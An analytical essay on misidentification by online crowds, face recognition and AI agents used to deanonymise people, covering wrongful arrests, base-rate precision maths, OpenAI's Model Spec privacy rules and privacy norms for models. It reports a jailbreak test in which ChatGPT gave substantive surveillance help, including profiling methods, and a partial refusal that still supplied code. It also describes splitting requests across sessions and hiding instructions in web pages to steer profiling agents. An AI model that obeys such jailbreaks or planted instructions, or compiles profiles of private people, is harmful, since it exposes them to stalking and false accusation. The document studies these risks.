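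Providence in 2025 offers a fairer comparison, because everyone was reacting to the same crime and the same poor footage over the same few days. The false accusation spread on X and other platforms, but O'Brien found such accusations largely absent from Reddit's Providence forum. He partly credits its volunteer moderators, and the chief moderator said he remembered the trauma that the false report in 2013 had caused. Many of the forum's members also lived nearby and might have met the accused student, which probably made them more careful than the wider crowd on X. One case can't separate the moderators' effect from the members', but it suggests that an enforced rule can keep an accusation off a forum even when people are frightened and know very little.

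Time and evidence probably explain most of the difference in how often these groups were right. A rule against publishing names limits how far a mistake spreads but doesn't make identifications more accurate. A wrong name sent to a tip line reaches a few investigators, while one posted on a public forum can reach millions of people within hours. If Reddit users had sent Tripathi's name only to the FBI, they would still have been wrong, but his sister would probably have slept through the night. Requiring a second source, as a Trace Labs judge can, should improve accuracy, but nobody has measured by how much.

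A resemblance can mislead the police too. In April 2021, FBI agents looking for a laptop stolen from the Capitol searched the home of a woman in Alaska who looked like someone in the footage. They later charged a different woman.

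## Does AI identify people more reliably than a crowd does?

No study appears to have compared an AI agent with an online crowd at identifying the same people. Agents have the better published record. When Lermen and colleagues ran an agent on Hacker News accounts, nine in ten of the names it offered were right, and no crowd has documented a rate close to that. But every account in that test belonged to someone with a public profile. The online crowd looking for the two Boston Marathon bombers had almost no way of finding them, and an agent in that position would probably be wrong much more often than in the Hacker News test.

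### How 90% can become 8%

In the Hacker News test, the agent named the right person for 67% of the accounts and the wrong person for about 7%. Suppose an investigator gives the agent 1,000 anonymous accounts, only 100 of which can be identified from public material. At the same rates, it would correctly name about 67 of those 100 and attach a wrong name to about 74 of the 1,000, so fewer than half of its names would be right.

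| Findable owners among 1,000 accounts | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 669 | 74 | 90% |
| 100 | 67 | 74 | 47% |
| 10 | 7 | 74 | 8% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row, and only the base rate (how often there is anyone to find) differs. An investigator seldom knows the base rate, and she could not tell from a list of 141 names that 74 of them were wrong.

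The table assumes that the agent names the wrong person equally often whether or not the account's owner is findable. The Hacker News test can't confirm this, because it included no unfindable owners. The agent might name the wrong person less often for such accounts, since nobody would fit well and it might abstain, or more often, since it could never find the right person to name instead. In the test, it failed to find the right person for about 110 accounts and gave a wrong name for 25 of those. If it gave wrong names at the same rate for all 900 unfindable owners, only about 24% of its names would be right. If it gave a wrong name for just 1% of them, about 80% would be right.

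Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong names should also hold for ordinary accounts, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often there. In their smaller tests, however, the agent gave wrong names for five of 25 Reddit users who posted in academic forums and for only one of 36 who had asked for feedback on their CVs. These samples are tiny, but the results hardly suggest a constant rate.

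### When matches are rare

A different experiment by Lermen and colleagues studied this problem directly. They split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later half, a year apart, and had a system match the halves. For 5,000 of the earlier halves, the right later half was among 10,000 candidates. For another 5,000 it was missing, so the correct response was to abstain. They could then measure mistakes on the two groups separately and combine them in a formula:

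Precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. TPR is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and FMR is the share that it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of accounts without a match for which the system names someone. The table above uses about 7.4% for both FMR and FPIR. When π is small, nearly all the wrong names come from accounts without a match, so FPIR largely determines the precision.

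Even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could find about 9% of the matches with 90% precision, which looks far better than the results in the table. The system scores its confidence in each match, and a user can reach this precision by setting the cutoff so high that the system offers no name for nearly everyone.

However, the experiment was too small to establish that figure. If one account in 10,000 has a match and the system has a 9% chance of finding it, the system will produce an average of 0.09 correct names per 10,000 accounts. Precision of 90% then allows only 0.01 wrong names per 10,000 accounts, or one per million. The experiment had just 5,000 accounts without a match, so the estimate can only come from a cutoff at which the system made no mistakes on them. If the system's true error rate were one in 10,000, it would still have had a 61% chance of making no mistakes,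 and its precision would be about 8%. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

A high confidence cutoff also suits mass searches better than searches for one person. A government working through a million accounts can act on the few hundred most confident matches and ignore the rest. An investigator who wants to know who attacked one cyclist will usually get no answer at that cutoff, and she may be tempted to lower it until she gets a name.

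### Arrests after face-recognition searches

Police in the United States have used AI to identify people from photographs for years, and some of their mistakes are well documented. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, September 2026) reports on a 38-year-old Jacksonville man it calls Nick. Officers running a child-sex sting arrested him for soliciting a child online, which he hadn't done. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter. According to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026), the lead officer relied on face recognition "to jump to a conclusion instead of fully investigating the crime", but did not act dishonestly.

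Another Florida case shows how such a mistake can develop. Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, is suing the police over his arrest. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from the American civil liberties group the ACLU, sets out his allegations, which no court has yet ruled on. In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. A police officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The county sheriff's office ran pictures of the suspect through face-recognition software and reported that Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features".

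The investigator had good reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. Licence-plate readers had recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. Dillon told the investigator by phone that he had never been to the town and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the investigator left all of this out of his warrant application. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

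The software mistakenly ranked an innocent man highly. Such errors are to some extent unavoidable, because these systems return the most similar faces in a database whether or not the culprit is in it. If he isn't, every candidate is wrong. One Florida database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. In a search of that many images, the best wrong match may look more like the culprit than anyone the Boston crowd could have found.

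The "93%" made matters worse because an officer could easily read it as a 93% chance that Dillon was the man, when it actually measured how similar two mathematical descriptions of faces were.

The police's error was failing to check the match. In an investigation reproduced by the AI Incident Database, *The Washington Post* reviewed eight wrongful arrests and found that police could probably have ruled out most of the suspects beforehand through basic work such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. Later cases are similar. A Tennessee woman spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, although bank records placed her more than 1,200 miles away (Tom's Hardware, *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*). Common Dreams reports that a man accused of stealing a vehicle in Jacksonville had time sheets showing he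 was at work in North Carolina. The sheriff's office replied that face recognition was "just one tool in a large toolbox".

Police leaders already knew that a face-recognition match proves little. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, Jacksonville's sheriff told a reporter what he would say to an officer who came to him with only a match: "I would probably kick you out of my office." The Jacksonville Beach police had a written rule that matches were "strictly investigative leads", but the ACLU points out that the rule did not specify what an officer had to check before seeking a warrant. A similar warning at the bottom of an AI agent's report would probably have as little effect.

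The ACLU counted fifteen known wrongful arrests by July 2026. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many searches police made, how many led to the right person, and how many wrongful arrests never reached the press. At least 196 agencies had access to the Florida database alone, so fifteen could be a tiny fraction of the matches that police acted on. It could also be a serious undercount, since a defendant may never learn that police used software to identify him.

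Prejudice influenced whom the Boston crowd accused, and facial recognition software may also be biased. Most of the wrongful arrests have been of Black people, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, though Dillon, the Florida man, is white. Government tests found bias in most of the algorithms, but the best now show very small differences between groups. Better software may make false matches rarer and spread them more evenly across groups, but it won't ensure that officers check a suspect's alibi.

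### Haste and herding

An AI agent should make some errors less often than a crowd does. It can carry out in minutes the checks that frightened people skip, and it doesn't gain fame by being first to name the culprit. It can also tell the user that it has found nobody. On a forum, people who think none of the known faces fits tend not to post, so readers mostly see guesses.

Herding is harder to avoid. An agent working alone from a fixed set of evidence can't follow other people's opinions, but one with web search reads what the crowd has written. At three in the morning on 19 April 2013, it would have found thousands of posts, some by journalists, wrongly naming Sunil Tripathi as a suspect in the Boston Marathon bombing. To avoid repeating the mistake, it would have had to trace those posts back to his resemblance to a suspect and a false report that his name had been read out on police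 radio.

An agent could do that tracing faster than any reader. The dossier agent spotted false details planted about one volunteer, which is mildly encouraging, but a few decoys are much easier to catch than a rumour that newsrooms have repeated.

### Errors that AI adds

AI can also create the evidence that misleads a crowd. In January 2026 an immigration agent whose mask hid the lower half of his face shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. People used AI tools to "remove" the mask, and the resulting pictures spread widely. The camera had not recorded his mouth and jaw, so the tools generated plausible ones. A false name circulated alongside the pictures, and strangers directed their anger at uninvolved men with that name. The pictures may not have been the source of the name, but they gave people a clear face to compare with photographs of real men, whereas the Boston crowd knew that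 its images were blurred.

Language models can invent links in text too, as when the dossier agent mistook a cat's page for a sister's. Such mistakes are hard to notice because the surrounding report is fluent and often accurate. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS describe showing ChatGPT and Gemini an AI-generated picture of Times Square. Both accepted it as genuine and cited landmarks such as the Coca-Cola billboard as evidence. Those landmarks exist, but they only show that the picture depicts Times Square, and a fake would include them too.

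A report that names a person can have the same weakness. Suppose an agent says that a man lives in the right city, is about thirty and owns a grey jacket. All three statements may be true and carefully sourced but also fit several thousand other men.

A user's wording can change an AI model's answer. WITNESS staff gave Gemini a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv. When they asked a neutral question, Gemini identified the scene correctly. When they said they had read that the photograph showed the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and invented supporting details. During a manhunt, most people would ask a leading question, such as whether the man in the picture is someone whose name they have already seen.

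Misleading clues can also determine the answer. The WITNESS team added an Arabic street sign and military uniforms to a photograph of floods in Spain, and Gemini confidently placed the scene in Morocco after an earthquake. Social media users had made a similar mistake with the letters "CFD" on a hat at the Capitol.

These tests date from around October 2025 and covered places and events, not people's identities. WITNESS staff got better answers to at least one question when they asked it again later, and newer models may no longer make these mistakes. But as long as answers vary with the wording, a user who wants a particular name can keep rephrasing the question until a model gives it.

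If many people put similar questions to the same model, it may give them all the same wrong name, and each of them could then post it in good faith as their own finding. Most of the tweets about Tripathi were retweets, so an attentive reader could see that people were copying each other, but posts from people who had each consulted a chatbot would look like the results of separate investigations. This may be the most serious way AI could make crowds less reliable, although the Minneapolis pictures are the nearest thing to a documented example.

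### Do the investigators' remedies work?

Investigators guard against misidentification by looking for independent evidence, testing rival explanations, stating how confident they are and declining to name anyone when the evidence is weak. These safeguards can all work on an AI's output, but each is easy to do badly.

Dillon's case shows how evidence can seem independent when it isn't. After the face match, police showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, and she wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's. The software had picked Dillon because he resembled the culprit, and the other five men were included because they resembled Dillon, so he was likely to be the closest match in the set even though he was innocent. The ACLU argues that the manager's choice repeated the software's error. Witnesses had picked the wrong person from photographs in more than half of the fifteen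 known cases.

A witness's identification is much weaker evidence when software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit. Suppose, for illustration, that a face match has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and that a witness who sees the real culprit's photograph picks it 80% of the time. She might pick an innocent suspect who bears no special resemblance to the culprit 10% of the time, in which case her identification would raise the chance that police have the right man to about 47%. But she might pick an innocent suspect whom software chose for his resemblance 60% of the time, and her identification would then raise the chance to only about 13%. Detroit and Indiana now forbid police to arrest someone on the basis of a face match and a photo lineup alone.

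An investigator can test any supporting evidence by asking whether it would probably have looked different if the name were wrong. The licence-plate search passes this test, because Dillon's car might well have appeared in the records if he had been the culprit. The search didn't find his car, but the investigator carried on.

AI could help most with testing rival explanations, because an agent can look for an alibi with little effort. The ACLU of Georgia describes one of the fifteen cases, in which police arrested an Oklahoma woman for crimes in Maryland although her social media posts carried location tags from Oklahoma. An agent could have found those posts if they were public. But it couldn't have obtained the bank records, time sheets or licence-plate data that cleared or should have cleared other suspects. If an agent limited to open sources finds nothing in a suspect's favour, the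 suspect may still be the wrong person.

Investigators also have to be willing to change their conclusion when they find contrary evidence. Dillon says the investigator phoned him and heard about the scar, but replied, "I'm convinced it's you."

An agent's stated confidence is useful only if someone has checked it against results. Matches given 90% confidence should be correct about nine times in ten, and a developer can test this on people whose identities are already known. Lermen and colleagues found that the similarity between two text profiles, a measure much like the face-recognition score, poorly predicted whether a match was correct. Scores from a model that had reasoned about the evidence were much better predictors. But if a developer has checked the scores only on people with public profiles, they will be too high for a population in which most people can't be found.

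People can also leave out the uncertainty when they pass a result on, as Twitter users did in Boston. The ACLU describes a 2015 case in which Jacksonville's software gave a match a low confidence score. An analyst still sent the man's photograph and criminal record to officers and told them he was the likely culprit.

Abstaining prevents more harm than giving a low confidence score, because it leaves no name to pass on. But an agent that abstains also identifies fewer people. Of the 36 Reddit users who wanted feedback on their CVs, the agent identified just nine, though it made only one mistake. A war crimes investigator might accept that, since she can wait for more evidence. Someone who is frightened or angry may turn to a model that guesses more readily.

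### When does a second AI count as independent?

Investigators often ask a colleague to review a finding, and a second AI can do the same job for much less money. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, one company's model picked the most likely of 100 candidates and another company's model then judged whether the pair matched. When the second model reasoned for longer, the share of matches found at 99% precision rose from 36% to 45%. The extra reasoning made no real difference at 90% precision, so a careful reviewer seems to help most when the user can tolerate very few mistakes.

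A weaker reviewer can make the results worse. In a task matching people by their comments about films, Lermen and colleagues had a smaller model rank matches that a stronger model had already scored. At 99% precision, they identified 0.7% of the matches using the smaller model's ranking, compared with 3.1% using the stronger model's scores.

The benefit depends mainly on whether the second AI makes the same mistakes as the first. In the earlier example, the agent produced 67 right names and 74 wrong ones. Suppose a second AI approves 90% of the right names. If it also approves 10% of the wrong ones, about 60 right and 7 wrong names remain, and precision rises from 47% to 89%. If it instead approves half of the wrong names because it accepts the same coincidences as evidence, 37 of them remain and precision reaches only 62%.

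Models from different companies can make the same mistake. ChatGPT and Gemini, for example, both failed to detect that a picture of Times Square was fake. They may have been trained on much of the same material, and both were given the same image.

A reviewing agent that reads only the first agent's summary will inherit any error in it, such as a wrong home town, so the user should have it start from the original posts. It should reach its own answer before it sees the proposed name, and it should be allowed to answer that nobody fits. Even then, if someone has planted a false detail or altered a face in the source material, both agents may accept it as real. Only evidence from elsewhere, such as a second camera or a person who was there, can correct that.

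A developer can measure how independent two agents are by running the first on accounts whose owners she already knows, collecting the wrong names it gives, and counting how many the second rejects. The test should include many people who have no public profile, because they account for most of the wrong names when the base rate is low.

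## Which investigators' norms can be built into model behaviour?

A developer can train a model, regardless of who asks, to check its matches or to name nobody when the evidence is weak. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Several of its rules resemble investigators' norms, although OpenAI wrote them for all kinds of requests.

### OpenAI's rules on personal information

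In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models to withhold people's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". OpenAI therefore agrees with the Berkeley Protocol that a fact can still deserve protection after someone has posted it. Whether information counts as private depends partly on context, and a model may provide information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

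In one of OpenAI's examples, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a mistake. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline but offer to help the user reach her through official channels.

In another example, a user wants the emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company, supposedly to discuss a partnership. OpenAI marks two responses as wrong. One is a flat refusal. In the other, the model collects employees' names from LinkedIn, guesses their email addresses, sends test messages to see which ones bounce, and looks up their homes in property records. The correct response withholds the private details and suggests another way to approach the company.

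OpenAI ranks its rules by who may override them. The privacy rule is at the "root" level, so neither users nor the companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override it. Users can override a "user-level" rule by telling the model to ignore it.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. The new edition has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An investigator's code of ethics would presumably count, although different professions' codes conflict with one another.

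In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two editions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The root-level rules now put more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private information and less on preventing physical harm, which he considers a mistake. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older example of the mayor's phone number has the same weakness. Few people would object to either answer, but the example gives little help with a request to name a man in a video.

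Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Rules are easier to test, because anyone can check whether a model gives out a personal phone number. A model with good judgement might do better in cases that no rule covers, such as a request for a woman's running route and her gym's opening hours.

### How models respond

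OpenAI trains its models to reject requests for private information. But it acknowledges that they don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, as Newsroom America reports.

Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested how readily ChatGPT helps with surveillance. In spring 2026, Hussain sent 110 requests to the free website without logging in, each in a new session. Half were plain requests and half were jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's safeguards. Hussain read every response and recorded whether it gave substantive help.

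| Type of request | Requests | Responses with substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several kinds of surveillance | 12 | 11 |
| Planning cameras, sensors and other infrastructure | 15 | 12 |
| Profiling, locating or deanonymising individuals | 17 | 12 |
| Inferring health, politics and other sensitive attributes | 16 | 11 |
| Writing code for surveillance tools | 17 | 11 |
| Planning automated monitoring | 15 | 8 |
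| Producing disinformation or censorship | 18 | 8 |

ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks. The two sets described different tasks, so the difference between these results doesn't measure the effect of jailbreaking. In response to one plain request about profiling an individual, ChatGPT explained how to combine public records, social media and data brokers' listings to infer where someone lives and roughly what they do each day.

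These figures don't measure how often ChatGPT helps real users with surveillance. Hussain developed the requests partly by trial and error against ChatGPT, so wordings that work are probably overrepresented. One person judged all the responses, although two AI judges agreed with at least 84% of those judgements. OpenAI has released newer models since the test.

Some of the requests could have come from a journalist. Hussain asked how a non-democratic government might use AI to weaken a protest movement, and counted ChatGPT's description as substantive help, but a journalist covering such a government would want the same answer. Hussain acknowledges that journalists, police and stalkers can all use the same profiling techniques, and that a yes-or-no score can't distinguish between these users.

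In four cases, ChatGPT refused a request but supplied code for a narrower version of the task. Hussain considered this code harmful too, but two automated classifiers that researchers use to score such tests did not rate the responses as harmful overall. A developer who relied on those scores, or counted refusals, would have missed the code.

Commercial assistants seem stricter when a user asks for a finished profile. Lin, Pi and colleagues report in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* that Claude and ChatGPT's Deep Research tool often refused to compile one. The researchers profiled only members of their own team, all of whom had consented. They don't give refusal rates, so it is unclear how strict the assistants were.

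Hussain mostly asked for methods, designs and code, while Lin and colleagues wanted information about particular people, so the two findings are compatible. A model could refuse to write a dossier but explain how to make one. The refusal would still deter a casual user, who might not bother to follow the instructions, but it would do much less to stop someone who could give them to another agent.

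### Declining to name anyone

Some investigators' norms concern the quality of a finding, such as whether the evidence supports it. A model can follow these for every user because it can examine the evidence. Other norms concern why someone wants the finding and what they will do with it, which a model can only infer, mostly from what the user types.

Abstention is mainly a norm about quality. A model could follow it by naming a person only when the chance of being right exceeds a set threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a wrong name does *k* times as much harm as a right name does good. If a name has probability *p* of being right, offering it does more good than harm only when

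p > k × (1 − p), which is the same as p > k / (k + 1).

If a wrong name does nine times as much harm as a right name does good, the threshold for giving a name is a 90% chance that it is right. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 99%. But for a war crimes team that checks every lead, a wrong name might waste only an afternoon. If that harm is a quarter of the good a right name would do, the team should want to see any name with more than a 20% chance of being right.

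The same evidence can be enough to name someone for one purpose but not for another. A developer who can't tell users apart has to plan for someone who will post the name immediately, so a team investigating war crimes loses its weaker leads.

A high threshold also protects people less when many users ask the same question. Suppose a model correctly abstains 98% of the time and gives a wrong name 2% of the time. If 10,000 people ask it about a suspect during a manhunt, about 200 will receive a wrong name, and the rest will have no name to post. A user who asked 50 times in separate sessions would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong name, assuming the answers were independent.

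A developer could avoid much of this problem with a simpler rule: the model never suggests a name for an unidentified suspect based on resemblance alone. Legitimate investigators would lose little, because resemblance is weak evidence in a large population.

### Showing sources and rival explanations

In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asked models to cite sources, when possible, for any personal data they provide. Citations alone aren't enough. Earlier research cited by Lin and colleagues found that language models often cite pages that don't support their statements, and sometimes pages that contradict them.

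The San Diego team designed its own profiling system to avoid this. The system saves the material it retrieves, along with the web address and the time. Before finishing a report, it checks the claims against the saved material, and it is instructed to omit those with weak support. If the report gives the wrong employer, a reviewer can tell whether the mistake came from a web page or from the model's reading of it. Under the Berkeley Protocol, human investigators should keep similar records.

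When sources disagree, the system favours claims that appear often and fit its other findings, and it passes harder conflicts to a language model. Counting appearances is risky because copies of one rumour, such as the false claim about Sunil Tripathi after the Boston Marathon bombing, can look like independent sources. A model should instead count a claim's separate origins.

Users can also build a theory into their question, such as "Why did the man in the grey jacket attack the cyclist without provocation?" The model should point out that the clip doesn't show what happened before the first blow. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

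In the October edition, OpenAI kept objectivity as the model's default. The model shouldn't take sides just to please the user, but a user may explicitly ask for one perspective. A defence lawyer needs this option because her job is to make one side's case, but a user who has already decided that his neighbour is the attacker could use it to get a persuasive accusation.

Offering rival explanations can cause harm when those explanations name people. A model can safely list the possibilities when asked whether a fight was staged, but if it is asked who the attacker was, every man it lists could be innocent. The model should instead describe how little the evidence narrows the search, for example by estimating how many men in the city fit the description.

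### Correcting earlier answers

A model that finds new evidence against one of its earlier answers should tell the user at once and say which other conclusions no longer hold. It has everything it needs to do this within a single conversation. For example, if it said that the attack happened outside one pharmacy and then finds that the roofline matches another, it can withdraw the first location and anything that depended on it, such as the estimated time.

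Correcting an answer is much harder once the user has left. The user may have posted the answer, and the model may not find the contrary evidence until it is working for someone else. A developer could keep a record of every name its models suggested, so it could warn users later. But the record would contain many people whom the models had wrongly linked to crimes, and someone could steal it.

### Leaving bystanders out

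When a model verifies an event, it can describe people by their roles, such as the cyclist, the man in the grey jacket or the woman at the tram stop. It can do this without knowing who the user is, and the finding about the time and place stays the same.

A location can identify people even when their faces are blurred. If a clip shows the courtyard of a small women's refuge, publishing the exact location could endanger everyone who lives there. The model would have to find out what the building is before deciding how precisely to describe its location. A vaguer answer, such as the name of the city, protects the residents but makes the finding harder for readers to check.

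The model can also misjudge who is a bystander. In the assault video, a man who seems to be watching might have started the fight before the recording began. If so, leaving him out would be a mistake, but the model could correct it when more footage appeared. It couldn't undo the harm of naming a bystander as a participant.

### Collecting only what the question needs

A model can easily limit what it collects when the question is narrow. To find out when the attack happened, it might need a map, a weather record and the other copies of the video. It could stop once it had the answer, and it would have no reason to open the cyclist's social media accounts.

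A request for "everything about" a private person sets no limit on what the model collects. The model could ask the user for a narrower question, or leave out certain subjects by default, such as health, children and home addresses. It shouldn't assume that a request is harmless because the user supplied few details. Chen and colleagues built an agent that typically started with a person's full name and affiliation. Within ten minutes and for less than $3, it produced profiles that were more than 90% accurate.

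Judging each fact separately is inadequate because of the mosaic effect. A report containing 20 facts has 190 possible pairs, and any pair could reveal something that neither fact reveals alone. A model should therefore review the whole report before delivering it and consider how a hostile reader could use it. Hussain's results suggest that ChatGPT wasn't doing this well, because it helped with 11 of the 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance. The sample is small, but Hussain concludes that ChatGPT consistently failed to recognise the added risk of combining capabilities.

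Users can also divide a harmful investigation into requests that each look harmless. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's new edition forbids a model from getting around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. This should stop an agent from handing a forbidden search to a second agent. But if the user makes each request in a new session, the model may never process the requests together.

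The person under investigation might want to tell agents to stay away. Chen and colleagues assess a defence in which people hide instructions in their own pages to confuse profiling agents. This defence conflicts with another of OpenAI's rules, under which a model treats text on a web page as information and not as a command. Without that rule, a suspect could post an instruction telling every agent to blame someone else. But a model could decline to follow a defensive instruction and still take it as evidence that the person doesn't want strangers to profile them.

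### Never using a pretext

A ban on deceptive contact is one of the easiest norms to enforce, because a developer can see when an agent sends a message, submits a friend request or creates an account. The agent doesn't need to judge anyone's motives to obey the ban, and an agent without access to email or messaging can't break it.

OpenAI's example about the company's employees covers a related case. OpenAI treats sending test messages as the wrong response, and those messages are a form of contact whether they bounce or arrive. Contact can also be less obvious. On some websites, opening someone's profile notifies that person, so an agent that is only reading could still alert the subject of an investigation.

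A model could also write a deceptive message for the user to send. The ban would therefore have to cover drafting as well as sending, but it is hard to apply to drafts. A friendly note to a stranger about a shared interest in cycling might read the same whether it is sincere or the start of a deception.

The level at which a developer places a ban on pretexts also matters. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level. Side effects can include unwanted messages to third parties. If a ban on pretexts were also at the user level, the user could override it, even though it exists to protect someone else. Some quality norms raise the same problem. For example, a user who tells a model to leave out the caveats and just give a name is waiving a protection meant for the person named.

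### Asking about purpose

Before investigating a private person, a model could ask the user why. The answer would resemble the public-interest statement that investigators write, except that no colleague would read it and be able to object.

The question still has some value. A few users will answer honestly that they want to confront an ex-girlfriend, and the model can then refuse. Others may reconsider when they have to put their reason into words. A truthful answer also helps the model be more useful. In the mayor example, OpenAI's model asks about the purpose so it can suggest the right official channel.

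In that example, the user's answer doesn't get them the mayor's personal number. Anyone can invent a purpose, so as a general rule a model should probably use a stated purpose to narrow or redirect its help, but not to release information it would otherwise withhold. It could tell a user who says she is a journalist how to request court records, but it wouldn't give her a stranger's home address.

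The rule would deny information to some people who truthfully say they need it. A process server, for example, needs people's addresses to deliver court papers, and under this rule he would have to get them elsewhere.

### The same question from three people

Suppose a journalist, a victim and a stalker each upload the assault video and ask the same question: "When and where did this happen, who is the man in the grey jacket, and where does he live?" The journalist wants to report on the attack. The victim is the cyclist. The stalker is a former partner of the man in the grey jacket, who moved last year to get away from her.

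A model that follows the quality norms gives all three the same answer. It names the street, puts the attack at about six o'clock on Tuesday evening, and explains that the caption has the wrong date. It adds that the clip doesn't show how the fight began. It doesn't name the man, because it has only his appearance to go on, and it doesn't look for his address.

The journalist now has most of what she needs, and she can ask the police whether they have arrested anyone. The cyclist has learned nothing new, since he already knew when and where the attack happened. The model could explain how to report the attack and suggest that he ask the pharmacy and the tram company to save their footage before they record over it. This advice would be safe to give to everyone, because it gets the evidence to people who can act on it and doesn't tell the stalker where the man lives.

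But the stalker has still learned that the man was outside a particular pharmacy on Tuesday evening and may live nearby. A developer could prevent this only by stopping the model from locating street scenes that show people, which would rule out much of the verification that journalists and human rights investigators do. Most developers would probably accept the risk to the man, although he has had no say in it.

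Chen and colleagues analyse privacy using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. On this theory, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the context it came from. Each flow has five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. In this example, only the recipient and the terms differ between the three users, and those are the two features the model can't observe.

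If the model requires a reason for wanting the address, the journalist says that she is reporting on the attack. The cyclist says that the man attacked him and the police have done nothing. The stalker can give either answer. If the model gives the address to anyone who offers the cyclist's answer, the stalker can get it too. Even if the cyclist is telling the truth, he might be planning revenge.

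Now suppose the man is the city's deputy mayor. The public has a good claim to know that he attacked someone, so the journalist's case for naming him is much stronger. But the model would have to identify him to establish that he holds office, so a rule that lets it identify only public figures is circular. A developer could let the model compare the face only with photographs of officials, but if the attacker wasn't an official, the model might pick out whichever official looked most like him.

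### What refusals cost

A model that refused every request about a private person would block a lot of useful work, and fewer than half of the volunteers whom Paleka and colleagues profiled thought that an assistant should usually refuse to profile someone.

Suppose a reporter at a small newspaper suspects that a council contract went to the mayor's brother. The brother holds no office, and his family ties are personal information. A model that refuses every question about private people's relatives would protect the brother and hide any corruption. A human rights worker could have a similar problem when investigating a junior officer who may have no public profile but may have ordered beatings at a detention site.

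Partial help often works better than a refusal. For the contract, the model could check the company register, the council's declarations of interest and the minutes of its meetings. Those records exist partly to reveal such conflicts, and the model can read them without searching the brother's social media accounts. OpenAI similarly recommends that when a user asks for prohibited help with a legitimate goal, the model should decline the prohibited part and suggest other ways to reach the goal.

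People who want to check their own safety are harder to help. Chen and colleagues found that people worry about losing control of what strangers can learn about them. They want to know which information is exposed, where it came from and how serious the risk is. A woman who has left a violent partner might ask a model to find out whether her new address is online. If the model refuses, he may find the address before she knows it is exposed. But her former partner could make the same request by claiming to be her, and even a yes-or-no answer about an address could confirm his guess.

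The model could teach her to search for herself and to ask websites to remove what she finds. That is safer than producing a dossier, but it takes more of her time, and she could miss something an agent would find. The refusals that Lin and colleagues describe had the same effect, since they blocked profiles of people who had agreed to be profiled.

How much harm refusals prevent depends on what the refused users do next. When commercial assistants refused, Lin and colleagues could build their own system, and a skilled attacker could do the same. Hussain thinks that refusals are less likely to stop a skilled surveillance engineer, and that people with few technical skills have more to gain from a chatbot's help. A refusal might therefore lead a jealous former partner who can't program to give up, but it might have the same effect on a freelance reporter with no technical colleagues and no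 money for a researcher.

OpenAI accepts that its models will sometimes help the wrong person. The 2025 edition gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for. The model should answer in general terms, although a thief could ask the same question. OpenAI calls such abuse "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", and it may act against the user's account. But Hussain sent all 110 requests without logging in, so OpenAI had no account to act against.

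## Which norms need limits on who may use the tools?

The journalist, the cyclist and the stalker typed the same question about the assault video, so a model had to give all three the same answer. A company that knew who they were could treat them differently, for example by confirming that the journalist works for a newspaper and letting her search for the attacker's name.

Vetting users helps when applying norms that depend on facts outside the conversation. The public-interest test depends on the user's purpose. The rule that only trained people should approach survivors of sexual violence depends on the user's competence, and a police force's power to identify a suspect depends on its legal mandate.

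Competence and mandate are easier to check than purpose, because they change slowly and are documented, for example in a certificate or a statute. Purpose can change from one search to the next. A detective can use the same login to identify a robber one day and look up his own ex-wife the next. American police departments vet all their officers, but the Associated Press reported in 2016 that officers had been fired or suspended, or had resigned, more than 325 times in three years over misuse of confidential databases.

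### Declaring a permitted purpose

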